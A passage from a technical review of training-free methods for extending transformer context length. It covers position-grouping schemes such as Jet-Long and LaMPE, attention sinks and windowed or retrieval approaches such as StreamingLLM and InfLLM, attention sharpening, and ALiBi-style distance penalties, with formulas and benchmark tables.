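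m = m_max / (1 + e^(−(aℓ + b)))

where ℓ is the length of the text and a, b and m_max are constants for each model.

LaMPE then divides the distances r = i − j between a query i and a key j into three regions. It keeps the nearest h distances exact and compresses the middle evenly. The t largest distances keep their one-token spacing, but LaMPE shifts them to the end of the range:

r′ = r, if r ≤ h

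r′ = ⌊(m − h − t)/(ℓ − h − t) · (r − h) + h⌋, if h < r < ℓ − t

r′ = m − ℓ + r, if r ≥ ℓ − t

Suppose a model with a training length of 8,192 reads 32,768 tokens, with m = 6,144, h = 1,024 and t = 512. The middle region has 4,608 numbers for 31,232 distances, so about seven tokens share each number.

The third region lets the end of a prompt attend precisely to its beginning, which Zhang and colleagues consider useful because instructions often appear there. Without this region, scores fell significantly on some question-answering and code tasks. A region of only eight tokens restored them, though that is too short to hold most instructions. A simpler explanation might be that the region preserves access to the start-of-text marker, to which some heads attend heavily, but the experiment doesn't distinguish this from the effect of instructions.

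Replacing the fitted curve with a fixed range hurt performance more on RULER, and the gap widened as the texts got longer. The RULER results are better evidence for the curve than the PG-19 scores, because Zhang and colleagues fitted the curve to PG-19 perplexity.

LaMPE also changes positions within the training length, where no extension is necessary. On Llama 3 8B at 8K, this raised the RULER score from 88.8 to 90.6 percent. On Llama 3.1 8B, which has a training length of 128K, it raised accuracy at 128K from 54.8 to 92.6 percent on a task of retrieving the value stored under one key among many. This fits the view that models handle their largest trained distances badly. However, LaMPE slightly worsened Llama 2 7B's perplexity at 4K, from 7.13 to 7.29.

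*Adaptive Zooming via Relevance-Informed Positional Resource Allocation for Training-free LLM Context Extension* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by allocating positions according to relevance.

### Jet-Long

Jet-Long, which Tang and colleagues at NVIDIA released in July 2026, needs no fitted curve. It calculates the group size from the current length of the text:

G = max(1, ⌈ℓ/L⌉)

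where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Keys up to 2,048 tokens back keep their exact distances, and for all others both the query and the key use ⌊position/G⌋. Up to the training length, G is 1 and the model works exactly as before.

Suppose a model with a training length of 32,768 tokens reads a text of 100,000 tokens. The text is 3.05 times the training length, which rounds up to G = 4. Position 90,000 becomes 22,500, and the last position, 99,999, becomes 24,999. Positions 40,000 to 40,003 all become 10,000.

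Because G is a whole number, it changes in steps. At 98,304 tokens, three times the training length, G is 3 and the highest position number is 32,767. One more token raises G to 4, and the highest position number drops to 24,576.

Jet-Long also has no term like the one that joins Self-Extend's two ranges. From position 99,999, a key 2,048 tokens back appears 2,048 away, but the next key further back appears only 512 away. Some distant tokens therefore look closer than tokens inside the exact window. This does not seem to do much harm. On Qwen3-1.7B at 128K, where the two methods use similar group sizes of 4 and 5, Jet-Long scored higher than Self-Extend on RULER.

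### What tokens lose when they share a number

Suppose tokens 40,000 to 40,003 are "Ben", "paid", "Anna" and "back". If positions are grouped in fours, all four words appear 14,999 positions away from token 99,999, so RoPE doesn't encode the word order that shows who paid whom.

The model may still be able to use the order. The token "Anna" attended to "Ben" and "paid" at their exact distances, because they were inside its window, so from the second layer on, the vector for "Anna" can carry the fact that Anna received the money. The token at 99,999 can use that information without knowing the exact position of "Anna". It is harder for a head to find, say, the third token after a distant match, because the positions no longer separate the candidates.

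When Tang and colleagues removed the exact window from Jet-Long on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, RULER scores at 64K, 96K and 128K fell to between 1.1 and 4.9 percent. With a window of only 256 tokens, they were between 64 and 84 percent. Window size made little difference from 512 to 4,096 tokens, where every result was within two points of the best at each length.

This collapse is far more severe than the slight rise in perplexity that grouping alone caused in the Llama 2 chat model, though the comparison is loose because the models differ. A plausible explanation is that a model can guess many words of a novel from a slightly scrambled context, but has to copy digits in order to return a hidden number. A head that misses the previous token at every other position can't do that reliably.

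### Whole numbers or fractions?

Sharing position numbers within groups of tokens compresses distances about as much as position interpolation does. Interpolation by a factor of 4 moves position 40,003 to 10,000.75, and grouping by 4 moves it to 10,000. The slowest RoPE pairs rotate by a negligible angle over less than one position, so the two methods affect them almost equally. If slowing these pairs disturbs the heads that match content, as Gelberg and colleagues argue, then grouping disturbs those heads too.

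The difference does affect the fast pairs, since 0.75 of a position rotates the fastest one by about 43 degrees. Grouping also has the advantage of keeping every distance a whole number, so the model has seen each resulting combination of angles in training.

To compare the two approaches, Tang and colleagues kept Jet-Long's exact window on Qwen3-1.7B and changed how the model handles everything beyond it. On RULER, reusing positions scored 7.0 points higher at 64K than slowing the frequencies as YaRN does, and 4.3 points higher at 128K. The result favours reuse, but it does not isolate the effect of whole-number positions, because YaRN also leaves the fast pairs at full speed, whereas grouping compresses all pairs equally. The comparison also covers only the smallest of the three models.

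Interpolation did better on four of the 13 tasks at 128K. Two require finding one item among many similar ones, one requires finding the most common words in a list, and one is question answering. Tang and colleagues suspect that lost spacing within groups explains some of these cases and propose combining the two approaches by distance, but they have not tested either idea.

### The cost of two kinds of attention

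Methods with an exact window and a grouped range need two versions of the attention scores. A simple implementation computes both in full and picks the right one for each pair of tokens, but storing a score for every pair is impractical for long texts. Most software relies on FlashAttention, a kernel (a low-level routine for the graphics processor) that computes the scores in blocks and returns only the finished output, so the user can't swap individual scores.

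Jet-Long gets around this by calling the kernel three times when it reads the prompt. Call A covers the neighbour window with exact positions. Call B covers the whole text with grouped positions. Call C covers the neighbour window again, with grouped positions. Each call returns an output O and a total W, the sum of the exponentials of its scores. The combined output is

O = (W_A · O_A + W_B · O_B − W_C · O_C) / (W_A + W_B − W_C)

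Subtracting C removes the neighbours' grouped scores from B, and adding A replaces them with exact scores. If the totals are 6 for A, 10 for B and 4 for C, the denominator is 12, with 6 from neighbours and 6 from distant tokens. The result equals a single softmax over the correct scores, apart from rounding errors.

Dual Chunk Attention also makes three calls, but they cover separate parts of the text, so the total number of attention scores does not grow. On Llama 2 7B, An and colleagues measured speed and memory use close to those of ordinary FlashAttention.

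Tang and colleagues wrote a kernel that fuses Jet-Long's three calls. To measure how much the method itself slows processing, they compared this kernel with a control, the same kernel without the two kinds of attention. Between 64K and 128K tokens, on three sizes of Qwen3, Jet-Long processed prompts 7 to 12 percent more slowly than the control and 12 to 17 percent more slowly than FlashAttention-3, the standard choice for the H100 processors they used.

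Jet-Long needs its fused kernel to generate tokens quickly. With Qwen3-8B at 128K, fused Jet-Long generated 58 tokens per second, compared with 56 for FlashAttention-3 without any extension. Without the fusion, Jet-Long generated only 8. Users who run it with standard software should therefore expect much lower speeds than the headline figures.

### Stored keys during generation

If the group size G changes with the length of the text, the rotations of stored keys become outdated, as they do with Dynamic NTK. Changing G from 3 to 4, for example, changes the grouped position of almost every stored key.

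Jet-Long stores each key rotated to its exact position and temporarily rotates it to its grouped position when grouped attention needs it. RoPE rotations add up, so rotating the stored key by the difference between its grouped and exact positions gives the same result as rotating the original key to its grouped position. For position 40,000 with G = 4, the grouped position is 10,000, so the correction is −30,000 positions. The stored key does not change, so exact attention can still use it.

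Self-Extend needs two rotated versions of each key, and its standard implementation was too slow or used too much memory for Tang and colleagues to test at 512K tokens and beyond. Dual Chunk Attention needs only one version, because a key's position number depends only on its place in its chunk, and only the query's number changes.

Jet-Long's correction is still approximate because it fixes the rotation of the old keys but not their content, which the model computed under the old group size. To measure the error, Tang and colleagues took Qwen3-1.7B from 98,304 to 98,305 tokens, where the group size G changes from 3 to 4, and compared normal generation with rereading the entire text at every step. The largest gap between their output scores grew from 0.17 to 0.88 at the change, but both procedures chose the same next token in all ten cases around it.

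In a larger check, 9,247 RULER answers during which the group size changed scored on average 0.74 points lower than comparable answers without a change, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.83 points lower to 0.35 higher. The error therefore seems small on RULER. The effect is unknown for coding agents, which often generate far longer outputs than these tests require.

### Interpolating scores instead of positions

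Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose Greedy Attention Logit Interpolation (GALI) in *A Training-Free Length Extrapolation Approach for LLMs* to avoid the distorted scores and lost local detail of earlier methods. GALI reuses whole-number distances where it can and elsewhere interpolates the attention scores rather than the positions.

In outline, if compression puts a token at a distance of 2.25, the model computes the scores for distances 2 and 3, both seen in training, and interpolates between them instead of rotating by 2.25 positions. Chen and colleagues used a similar straight line to bound the error of position interpolation. The line nearly matches the true curve for most RoPE pairs but differs visibly for the fastest-rotating pair. At half a token's distance, that pair's cosine is 0.88, while the midpoint between its cosines for distances 0 and 1 is 0.77.

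GALI does not need RoPE because it works on attention scores after they are computed. Li and colleagues expect it to suit any model whose attention weakens with distance, including models with ALiBi. Their experiments suggest that a model can do better on short texts when its positions cover a smaller range than usual, which is consistent with LaMPE's gains within the training length.

GALI has to compute the attention scores twice, and it can't use FlashAttention because it needs the individual scores. This limits the length of text it can read on ordinary hardware. When An and colleagues ran Llama 2 7B without FlashAttention, an 80 GB GPU reached its memory limit at 12K to 16K tokens.

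## Does it help to narrow or sharpen the model's attention?

Rescaling and position reuse keep the distances between tokens within the range seen in training, but every added token still takes some of the attention weight. Some fixes limit how many earlier tokens each token can attend to, so that softmax divides the weight among no more tokens than in training. Others keep all the tokens and multiply the attention scores by a factor greater than one, which shifts weight towards the tokens that already score highest.

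### Attention sinks

The simplest way to narrow attention is to delete the stored keys and values of all but the most recent tokens. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, tried this with Llama 2 13B on a 65,000-token book from PG-19. Keeping only the latest 1,024 tokens gave a perplexity of 5,158. Keeping the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020 gave 5.40.

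The first tokens of a text act as attention sinks, meaning they receive a large share of the attention. In Llama 2 7B, the 4,096th token often gives the first token more than half of its attention in every layer except the bottom two. The content of the first tokens hardly matters, since replacing the first four with line breaks still gave a perplexity of 5.60.

Xiao, Tian and colleagues start their explanation with softmax, which makes attention weights sum to one. A head with nothing relevant to attend to must still put its weight somewhere. Every later token can attend to the first tokens, so they are the easiest place for training to put unneeded weight. Suppose a head gives a sink 90 percent of its weight and spreads the other 10 percent over the rest of the text. Without the sink, softmax scales those other weights up tenfold, and the head passes on ten times as much of the text's content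 as in training.

Deleting stored keys is therefore different from giving the model a shorter text. If the model rereads the last 1,024 tokens from scratch, the first of them presumably becomes the new sink, so this baseline works well. But the model has to repeat this for every token it generates.

Leaving out the sink tokens hurts some models more than others. With 2,048 recent tokens and no sink, Falcon 7B had a perplexity of 17.90 on PG-19, and one sink token lowered it to 12.12. With 4,096 tokens, Llama 2 7B's perplexity fell from 3,360 without a sink token to 11.88 with one and 9.59 with four. Xiao, Tian and colleagues think Llama 2 needs several because its training sequences began at arbitrary points in a document, so no fixed token occupied the first position.

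Attention sinks seem to come mainly from training on short sequences. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), sinks largely disappeared when models were trained with the loss computed only at later positions, but remained when models also learned from short contexts, whatever the maximum length. Heads with sinks mostly attend to nearby tokens, and attending to the first token seems to be an easy way for them to reduce the influence of distant text.

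### Keeping the first tokens and a recent window

StreamingLLM, the method that Xiao, Tian and colleagues built on this finding, keeps the first four tokens and a rolling window of recent ones. It numbers tokens by their place in the stored set, not in the text. If the set holds tokens 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8, they get positions 0 to 6, and token 9, which the model is processing, gets position 7. The distance between two tokens therefore never exceeds the size of the set. As with Dynamic NTK, the software stores keys unrotated because their positions keep changing.

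With StreamingLLM, perplexity stayed stable over 4 million tokens of PG-19 books joined end to end, in models from the Llama 2, MPT, Falcon and Pythia families. On texts of 20,000 tokens, its perplexity nearly matched that of a baseline that rereads the recent text, and it generated tokens up to 22 times faster. A larger window didn't always help. Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 9.08 with a window of 2,044 tokens and 9.59 with 4,092.

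LM-Infinite, from Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LM-Infinite*, also keeps some initial tokens and a recent window, here as long as the training length L. It leaves the window's distances alone and caps the rest:

d′ = min(d, L)

Only the initial tokens lie beyond the window, so the cap affects only them. Keeping any number of initial tokens from 5 to 100 worked about equally well. Han and colleagues give a different reason for keeping the initial tokens, which is compatible with the softmax explanation. In Llama 2, the hidden vectors of roughly the first 25 tokens lie far from those of all later tokens, so a head that can't attend to them produces outputs unlike any it produced in training.

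The table gives their perplexities at different positions in arXiv papers.

| Model | 2K | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, unmodified | 3.8 | 10,000 | 60,000 | 68,000 | 49,000 |
| LLaMA 7B, LM-Infinite | 4.4 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, unmodified | 3.4 | 3.8 | 8,500 | – | – |
| Llama 2 7B, LM-Infinite | 4.3 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 6.5 |

LM-Infinite clearly prevents the collapse, but the smaller differences mean little. A perplexity of 1.0 would mean near-certainty about every token, and few of the papers were 32K tokens long. Han and colleagues also describe the method as changing nothing within the training length, yet the two Llama 2 rows differ by 0.9 at 2K. The PG-19 results in *A Controlled Study* are probably a better guide, and there LM-Infinite had fallen behind the recent-text baseline at 16K tokens.

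Han and colleagues also ran Llama 2 on 200 million tokens, and the loss stayed low. They built the sequence by joining sampled arXiv papers, so nearly all the earlier text was unrelated to the paper the model was predicting. The run shows that the method is stable at extreme lengths, but it couldn't show any benefit from remembering distant text.

Their ablation on LLaMA 7B is more informative about causes. With narrowed attention but no cap, the loss exploded just past the training length, although only the distances to the initial tokens were unfamiliar. Those tokens are sinks, which receive so much of the weight that wrong scores on a few of them are enough to ruin the output. With the cap but no narrowing, the loss kept rising with length. Han and colleagues attribute this to dilution, but the cap also gives every token beyond 2K the same distance, so lost position information may explain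 part of it.

### What the model can no longer recall

Neither method lets a token attend to text that has left the window, except the few initial tokens. Some information could still survive indirectly, because the tokens in the window attended to older ones when the model processed them. Xiao, Tian and colleagues tested recall by feeding a model lines of information and asking about a line a fixed distance back. They used a version of Llama 2 7B already fine-tuned for 32K tokens. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

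| Distance to the answer, in tokens | 2,048 kept | 4,096 kept | 8,192 kept | 16,384 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 460 | 86 | 85 | 81 | 78 |
| 1,840 | 75 | 77 | 76 | 74 |
| 3,450 | 0 | 68 | 58 | 38 |
| 4,600 | 0 | 0 | 63 | 47 |
| 9,200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| 18,400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy dropped to zero once the answer left the window, so indirect traces did not help the model recall specific facts. Keeping more tokens also made the model worse at finding nearby answers.

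This is enough for a chat assistant that runs for days and answers questions about recent messages. Xiao, Tian and colleagues gave the chat version of Llama 2 70B a continuous stream of school science questions. With sinks and a recent window, it answered 91.4 percent of the easier set correctly, compared with 91.3 percent when it saw each question separately. With a recent window but no sinks, it answered 0.1 percent. They say that StreamingLLM is unsuitable for summarising long documents or answering questions about them. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, Llama 2 7B scored 11.6 with the four sinks and 3,496 recent tokens, and 18.7 when it read only the first and last 1,750 tokens.

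### Bringing distant text back

LM-Infinite has an optional step that restores some access to the middle of the text. In every layer above the fifth, each head also attends to the five middle tokens with the highest attention scores, treating them all as if they were half the training length away. With this step, the chat version of Llama 2 7B found a hidden number in 16K-token texts 79.1 percent of the time. The same model reading only the last 4K tokens found it 27.3 percent of the time, about as often as the number fell within those tokens. On Qasper, a set of questions about scientific papers, the gain was much smaller, from 30.1 to 31.3.

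*InfLLM* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) retrieves whole passages. Like the window methods, it keeps the first 128 tokens and the most recent 4K. It splits everything else into blocks of 128 tokens and stores them in the computer's main memory, which is larger and cheaper than the graphics processor's. The model then needs a quick way to tell which blocks matter without scoring every stored token.

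For this, InfLLM picks four tokens to represent each block. It gives the token at position m the score

r_m = (1/w) · Σ_j q_(m+j) · k_m

where j runs from 1 to w, the size of the recent window. This is the average match between the token's key and the queries of the w tokens that followed it, so a high r_m means that the token mattered to the text around it. The four highest-scoring tokens in a block represent it.

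When the model processes new tokens, InfLLM adds up the dot products between their queries and each block's four representative keys. It loads the blocks with the highest totals, 96 for Mistral 7B and 32 for Llama 3 8B, and gives all their tokens a distance equal to the window size. The model already computes these queries and keys, so InfLLM doesn't need to train a separate search model.

Suppose Llama 3 8B is processing a text of 100,000 tokens. About 95,800 of them lie outside the window and the initial tokens, and these form about 750 blocks. InfLLM retrieves 32 of the blocks, or 4,096 tokens, so each new token attends to about 8K earlier tokens, roughly as many as in training.

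Xiao, Zhang and colleagues tested it on ∞-Bench, a set of tasks whose texts average 145,000 tokens. The table gives one average for the three retrieval tasks and another for the other four, which cover question answering, summaries and mathematics.

| Method | Mistral 7B, retrieval | Mistral 7B, other | Llama 3 8B, retrieval | Llama 3 8B, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, within its native window | 24.1 | 26.0 | 7.5 | 26.5 |
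| StreamingLLM | 19.2 | 23.2 | 5.7 | 24.2 |
| NTK-aware scaling to 128K | 68.7 | 26.1 | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| Self-Extend to 128K | 71.9 | 24.5 | 66.7 | 16.4 |
| InfLLM | 97.6 | 27.7 | 68.0 | 27.8 |

InfLLM leads in every column, but nearly all of its advantage over the unmodified model is in retrieval. On the other tasks it gains less than two points over a model that can attend to only a fraction of the text. It is therefore a good choice for looking up a fact in a book, but much less convincing for questions that draw on the whole book, because it can load only a few thousand tokens at a time and picks them by their similarity to the current ones.

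Retrieval also gave uneven results. On a task of finding the value stored under one key among many, InfLLM scored 96.8 percent with Mistral but 5.0 percent with Llama 3, for which it loads a third as many blocks. Llama 3 scored 23.2 percent after fine-tuning on long text, and 55.8 percent with both fine-tuning and InfLLM.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues attribute the weaker results of NTK-aware scaling and Self-Extend to distraction by irrelevant text. The total failure of NTK-aware scaling on Llama 3 could also come from a scaling factor too small for a sixteenfold extension.

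Turning off block retrieval during reading, and allowing it only during answering, lowered Mistral's score on the key-value task from 96.8 to 85.2 and its score on open questions from 15.7 to 12.0. The model seems to need distant text to process what it reads, as well as to produce the answer. Mistral with InfLLM found a hidden five-digit number, an easier task, every time in texts of up to 1,024K tokens.

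### Sharpening the scores

Sharpening multiplies all attention scores by a factor λ greater than one before softmax, which widens the gaps between them. The model can still attend to every token. In the earlier dilution example, a relevant token that scored 8 above each of 128,000 irrelevant tokens received about 2 percent of the weight. With λ = 1.2, its lead grows to 9.6 and, since e^9.6 is about 14,800, its weight rises to 14,800 / (14,800 + 128,000), or about 10 percent. Restoring the 43 percent it had among 4,000 tokens requires a λ of about 1.43.

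The same factor also sharpens attention in short texts, which needed no correction. With 4,000 irrelevant tokens, for example, λ = 1.2 raises the relevant token's weight from 43 to 79 percent. Sharpening also gives more weight to whichever token scores highest, even when that token is the wrong one. This may be why it helped so little in the RoPE model that Wang and colleagues tested, whose rotation angles were wrong past the training length. YaRN also sharpens attention, but it corrects the angles first.

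Wang and colleagues' NoPE model is a better test of sharpening alone because it has no position signal, and so no angles to correct. A factor of 1.2 kept it working at twice its training length, but it needed about 1.5 at four times the length and 1.8 at eight times. They also tried factors that apply only past the training length or that grow with position, but neither worked better than one factor for the whole text. They speculate that if early tokens attend too diffusely, the vectors those tokens pass on make it harder for later tokens to focus.

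One factor cannot suit every head, because some heads concentrate on a few tokens and others spread their attention widely. Wang and colleagues therefore gave each of the model's 704 heads its own factor. They froze the weights and tuned only these factors by gradient descent, on 6 to 30 million tokens of text at the target length. Heads with more concentrated attention ended up with larger factors. The table gives perplexity on PG-19, where the model scores 14.6 at 2K without sharpening.

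| Model, trained at 2K | 2K | 4K | 8K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoPE, one factor of 1.5 | 19.0 | 20.2 | 45.3 | 224.1 |
| NoPE, one factor of 1.8 | 30.4 | 42.4 | 69.1 | 198.8 |
| NoPE, 704 factors tuned for 8K | 15.7 | 15.3 | 21.1 | 721.7 |
| NoPE, 704 factors tuned for 18K | 18.3 | 19.0 | 18.8 | 30.4 |
| RoPE with YaRN, no tuning | 14.5 | 14.5 | 15.0 | 17.1 |

Separate factors extend the usable length much further than a single factor and do less harm to short texts. But on PG-19, none of the NoPE results has a perplexity lower than 14.6, which the unmodified model would score by reading only the last 2K tokens. On the mathematical documents in Proof-pile, the perplexity at 8K was 3.2, against 3.5 for that baseline. YaRN, applied without tuning to the matching RoPE model, did better than the tuned factors on PG-19 at every length. The 704-factor method is barely training-free, since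 it leaves the weights alone but needs gradient descent on long texts.

### A factor that grows with the text

Since dilution grows with length, the factor arguably should too. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, replaced the fixed factor with s · ln n, where n is the number of tokens a query can attend to and s is a constant that each head learns. The weight of a token with score z_i becomes

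n^(s·z_i) / Σ_j n^(s·z_j)

To find this formula, Nakanishi let a small model learn a separate multiplier for every length from 1 to 1,024 tokens. The learned values closely followed a logarithmic curve.

As the text grows, the largest weight tends to one if the best token's score leads every other by more than 1/s, where s is the constant, and to zero if all the scores lie within 1/s of one another. In the dilution example, setting s to 0.12 makes the factor 1 at 4,000 tokens and about 1.42 at 128,000. The relevant token's weight then falls only from 43 to about 40 percent, because its lead of 8 is just under 1/s, which is about 8.3.

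Nakanishi tested Scalable Softmax on models with 162 million parameters and a training length of 1,024 tokens. After training, Nakanishi raised every model's RoPE base from 10,000 to 500,000 and measured the loss on texts of up to 20,000 tokens.

- Models that used Scalable Softmax from the start kept a low loss up to about ten times the training length. After some fine-tuning on short questions, they could also find a seven-digit number in texts of that length. The ordinary model failed at both.
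- A model that switched to it for the last 25,000 of 200,000 training steps came close on loss but remained well behind on finding the number.
- A model that switched only after training, with s set so that the average factor was about one, found the number far more often than the ordinary model. But it did worse than the model that switched during training, and its loss was higher on short texts.

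Only the last of these is training-free, and it gave the weakest result of the three. Scalable Softmax is therefore mainly useful to developers who are about to train a model. Bianchessi, Aguirre and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* as a complement to position schemes, because it addresses only the fading of attention.

Other experiments support sharpening that grows with length. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) tested how well a model could find facts hidden in text. The model combined ordinary attention with a kind that needs less computation. Without sharpening, it generalised poorly to longer texts. Sharpening by a constant factor of 1.5 helped, and sharpening by a factor that grew with the logarithm of position helped more.

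Theoretical work also supports logarithmic growth, but only under certain assumptions. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, analysed a simplified model of attention. All the tokens' vectors collapsed towards one direction when the factor grew more slowly than ln n, and each token attended only to itself when it grew faster. Other early analyses had found rates from √(ln n) to (ln n)². Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, showed that the right rate depends on how many tokens score close to the best one. In the dilution example, every competitor scores exactly 8 lower, which leads to a logarithm. If near-ties become more common as the text grows, the factor has to grow faster.

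Meta uses sharpening in Llama 4 Scout, which it advertises with a context of 10 million tokens, according to the announcement quoted in *llama 4*. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) reports that Scout applies the sharpening at inference time and alternates RoPE layers with layers that have no position signal. Meta credits both with improving length generalisation but doesn't separate their effects.

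## Can a model do without position signals that run out?

The fixes so far work around RoPE angles that did not occur in training. A developer can also avoid those angles by pretraining with a position signal that behaves predictably at any distance, or by deleting RoPE near the end of pretraining. Both options require further training for a finished RoPE model. A model with a different signal can handle longer text without retraining, but its developer has to choose that signal before pretraining starts. Deleting RoPE also works on a finished model, but it takes billions of tokens of further training, all at the original length.

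### ALiBi

In 2021 Press and colleagues proposed ALiBi, short for attention with linear biases. It uses no position vectors and no rotation. Instead it subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens:

score(m, n) = q_m · k_n / √d − a · (m − n)

Each head has its own slope a, fixed before training. With eight heads the slopes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/256. With more heads the slopes are closer together, so sixteen heads, for example, have slopes from about 0.71 down to 1/256. Press and colleagues also tried learning the slopes during training, but those models did not extrapolate well.

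Softmax exponentiates each score, so subtracting a penalty multiplies the token's unnormalised weight by e^(−a · distance). In the gentlest head, a token 2,560 positions back has a penalty of 2,560/256, or 10, which multiplies its weight by about 0.00005. The steepest head reaches the same penalty after 20 tokens. A distant token can still get much of the attention if its content score is high enough, but in the gentlest head that score must be higher by 1 for every 256 tokens of distance, or by 128 at 32,768 tokens.

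Press and colleagues included ALiBi in their Wikipedia test of models with about 250 million parameters, trained on 512-token segments. The table gives perplexity by segment length.

| Position signal | 512 | 1,012 | 2,512 | 5,512 | 15,512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine and cosine vectors | 20.05 | 43.54 | 132.41 | 240.44 | 406.01 |
| RoPE | 20.07 | 21.37 | 31.58 | 43.14 | 79.25 |
| ALiBi | 19.73 | 18.73 | 18.41 | 18.36 | 18.31 |

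A larger model with ALiBi, 1.3 billion parameters and a training length of 512 tokens had a perplexity of 9.79 at 512 tokens, 9.30 at 1,024 and 9.54 at 2,048. An otherwise identical model with sine and cosine position vectors had a perplexity of 105.42 at 2,048. These results were published in 2021, and BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, used ALiBi the following year.

Press and colleagues found that the falling perplexity in the table came from the early token curse, which affects longer segments less when segments are scored separately, and not from a benefit of distant text. When they repeated the test with a window that slides one token at a time, the model trained at 512 tokens scored 17.98 at 512 and 18.30 at 3,072. A model trained at 3,072 tokens scored 16.96 at that length, so the distant text did contain useful information. Press and colleagues concluded that ALiBi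 might not be using context beyond its training length.

### How far back ALiBi looks

*Dissecting Transformer Length Extrapolation via The Lens of Receptive Field Analysis* (2022) compared ALiBi with windowed attention, in which each token attends only to the most recent w tokens. Chi, Rudnicky and colleagues trained small 12-layer models on sequences of 512 tokens. They measured perplexity on the last token of each of 1,000 text segments and varied only the amount of text before it, which rules out the early token curse. The table gives results on arXiv papers.

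| Model, trained at 512 | 512 | 1K | 2K | 4K | 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALiBi | 5.57 | 5.64 | 5.94 | 5.95 | 5.95 |
| Window of 100 tokens | 7.04 | 7.02 | 7.03 | 7.02 | 7.02 |
| Window of 160 tokens | 6.41 | 67.4 | 67.5 | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| Window of 320 tokens | 6.04 | 178 | 202 | 202 | 202 |

Perplexity stays flat with a window of 100 tokens but not with one of 160. Information can travel up to one window length per layer, so a 12-layer model with a window of 100 could in principle use tokens 1,200 positions back, well past the training length. To measure how far back tokens affected predictions in practice, Chi and colleagues computed the gradient of the prediction with respect to each input token, which measures how much a small change to that token would alter the prediction. They then counted how many of the most recent tokens accounted for 99 percent of the total, and called this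 number the empirical receptive field.

For windows of up to 100 tokens, the receptive field was smaller than 512 tokens. For windows of 120, 160 and 320, it was 768, 1,024 and 1,536 respectively, and all three models failed on longer text. A model therefore seems to stay stable if its training length covers the distance it uses. Chi and colleagues tested this by retraining the 160-token-window model on sequences of 1,024 tokens. Its perplexity stayed at 6.2 on text of 2K to 8K tokens.

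ALiBi falls between these cases. In the head with the weakest distance penalty, a token 512 positions back keeps 13.5 percent of its unpenalised weight, so a model trained at 512 tokens attends to some text further back than any it saw in training, and handles it slightly badly. At 2,048 tokens back, the share is 0.03 percent. This fits the perplexity curve, which rises a little up to 2K and then stays level. Chi and colleagues also deleted all but the latest 2,048 tokens from ALiBi's stored keys and values. On arXiv papers, perplexity was then 5.59 at 4K, 8K and 16K, compared with 5.58 at 4K and 8K with everything kept, so the older text contributed almost nothing.

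A model with a soft window would therefore produce the same flat curve. Stability in practice may also be weaker than in these small experiments. The ALiBi model MPT-7B-chat, for example, collapsed at four times its training length without Self-Extend.

### When the penalty guarantees a flat curve

Qin, Zhong and Deng (2023), in *Exploring Transformer Extrapolation*, looked for a mathematical condition under which a penalty makes a model stable at any length. Let b_t be the factor by which the penalty multiplies the weight of a token t positions back, so that b_t = e^(−a·t) in ALiBi. Their condition is that the sum

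b_0 + b_1 + b_2 + b_3 + …

approaches a finite total as the text grows.

The proof compares full attention with attention limited to the latest j tokens. Let F be the share of attention weight on tokens outside that window. The full output is (1 − F) times the average value vector inside the window plus F times the average outside it. The windowed output is the inside average, so the two outputs differ by F times the gap between the averages. If no value vector is longer than l, that difference is at most 2l · F. Queries and keys of limited length can raise a token's weight by only a limited factor, so F shrinks with the remainder of the sum beyond b_j. If the sum is finite, a large enough j makes the remainder as small as one likes, and full attention then behaves like windowed attention.

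For the ALiBi head with the weakest penalty, the sum is about 256. The head therefore spreads its weight over the equivalent of that many unpenalised tokens, however long the text is, so ALiBi also avoids dilution.

Qin and colleagues tested the condition with four new penalties in models trained at 512 tokens. Two of them, b_t = 1/t² and b_t = e^(−(ln t)²), have finite sums. The other two, 1/t and 1/(t ln t), just fail the condition because their sums grow without limit, though very slowly. On Wikipedia text, the 1/t² model's perplexity fell from 24.25 at 512 tokens to 21.90 at 9,216, though the fall probably reflects the early token curse, as it did for ALiBi. With both 1/t and 1/(t ln t), perplexity rose rapidly on all four datasets. If every token in a 9,216-token text had the same content score, tokens more than 512 positions back would receive about 0.1 percent of the weight with 1/t²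 and about 30 percent with 1/t.

In practice, the sum must be small compared with the training length, not just finite. Any positive ALiBi slope gives a finite sum, but when Chi and colleagues made every slope 64 times gentler, perplexity on arXiv papers rose from 5.70 at 512 tokens to 96.0 at 4K. The gentlest head in that model has a sum of about 16,000, while the training length was 512.

The condition guarantees stability by making distant text irrelevant, so a model that satisfies it can't gain much from the beginning of a book.

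### Penalties that fade more slowly

Several later schemes try to keep some attention on distant text. KERPLE, which Chi and three co-authors proposed in 2022, replaces the straight-line penalty with a logarithmic one:

penalty at distance t = r₁ · ln(1 + r₂ · t)

Each head learns r₁ and r₂, and the weight falls as a power of the distance instead of exponentially. Chi and colleagues derived a similar curve, Sandwich, from the old sine and cosine vectors, and it has no learned parameters. In Sandwich's gentlest head, the penalty at distance t is roughly 0.825 · ln(1 + t). This multiplies the weight of a token 2,560 positions back by about 0.0015, some 30 times ALiBi's factor. At 32,768 positions the factor is still about 0.0002, while ALiBi's is below 10^−55.

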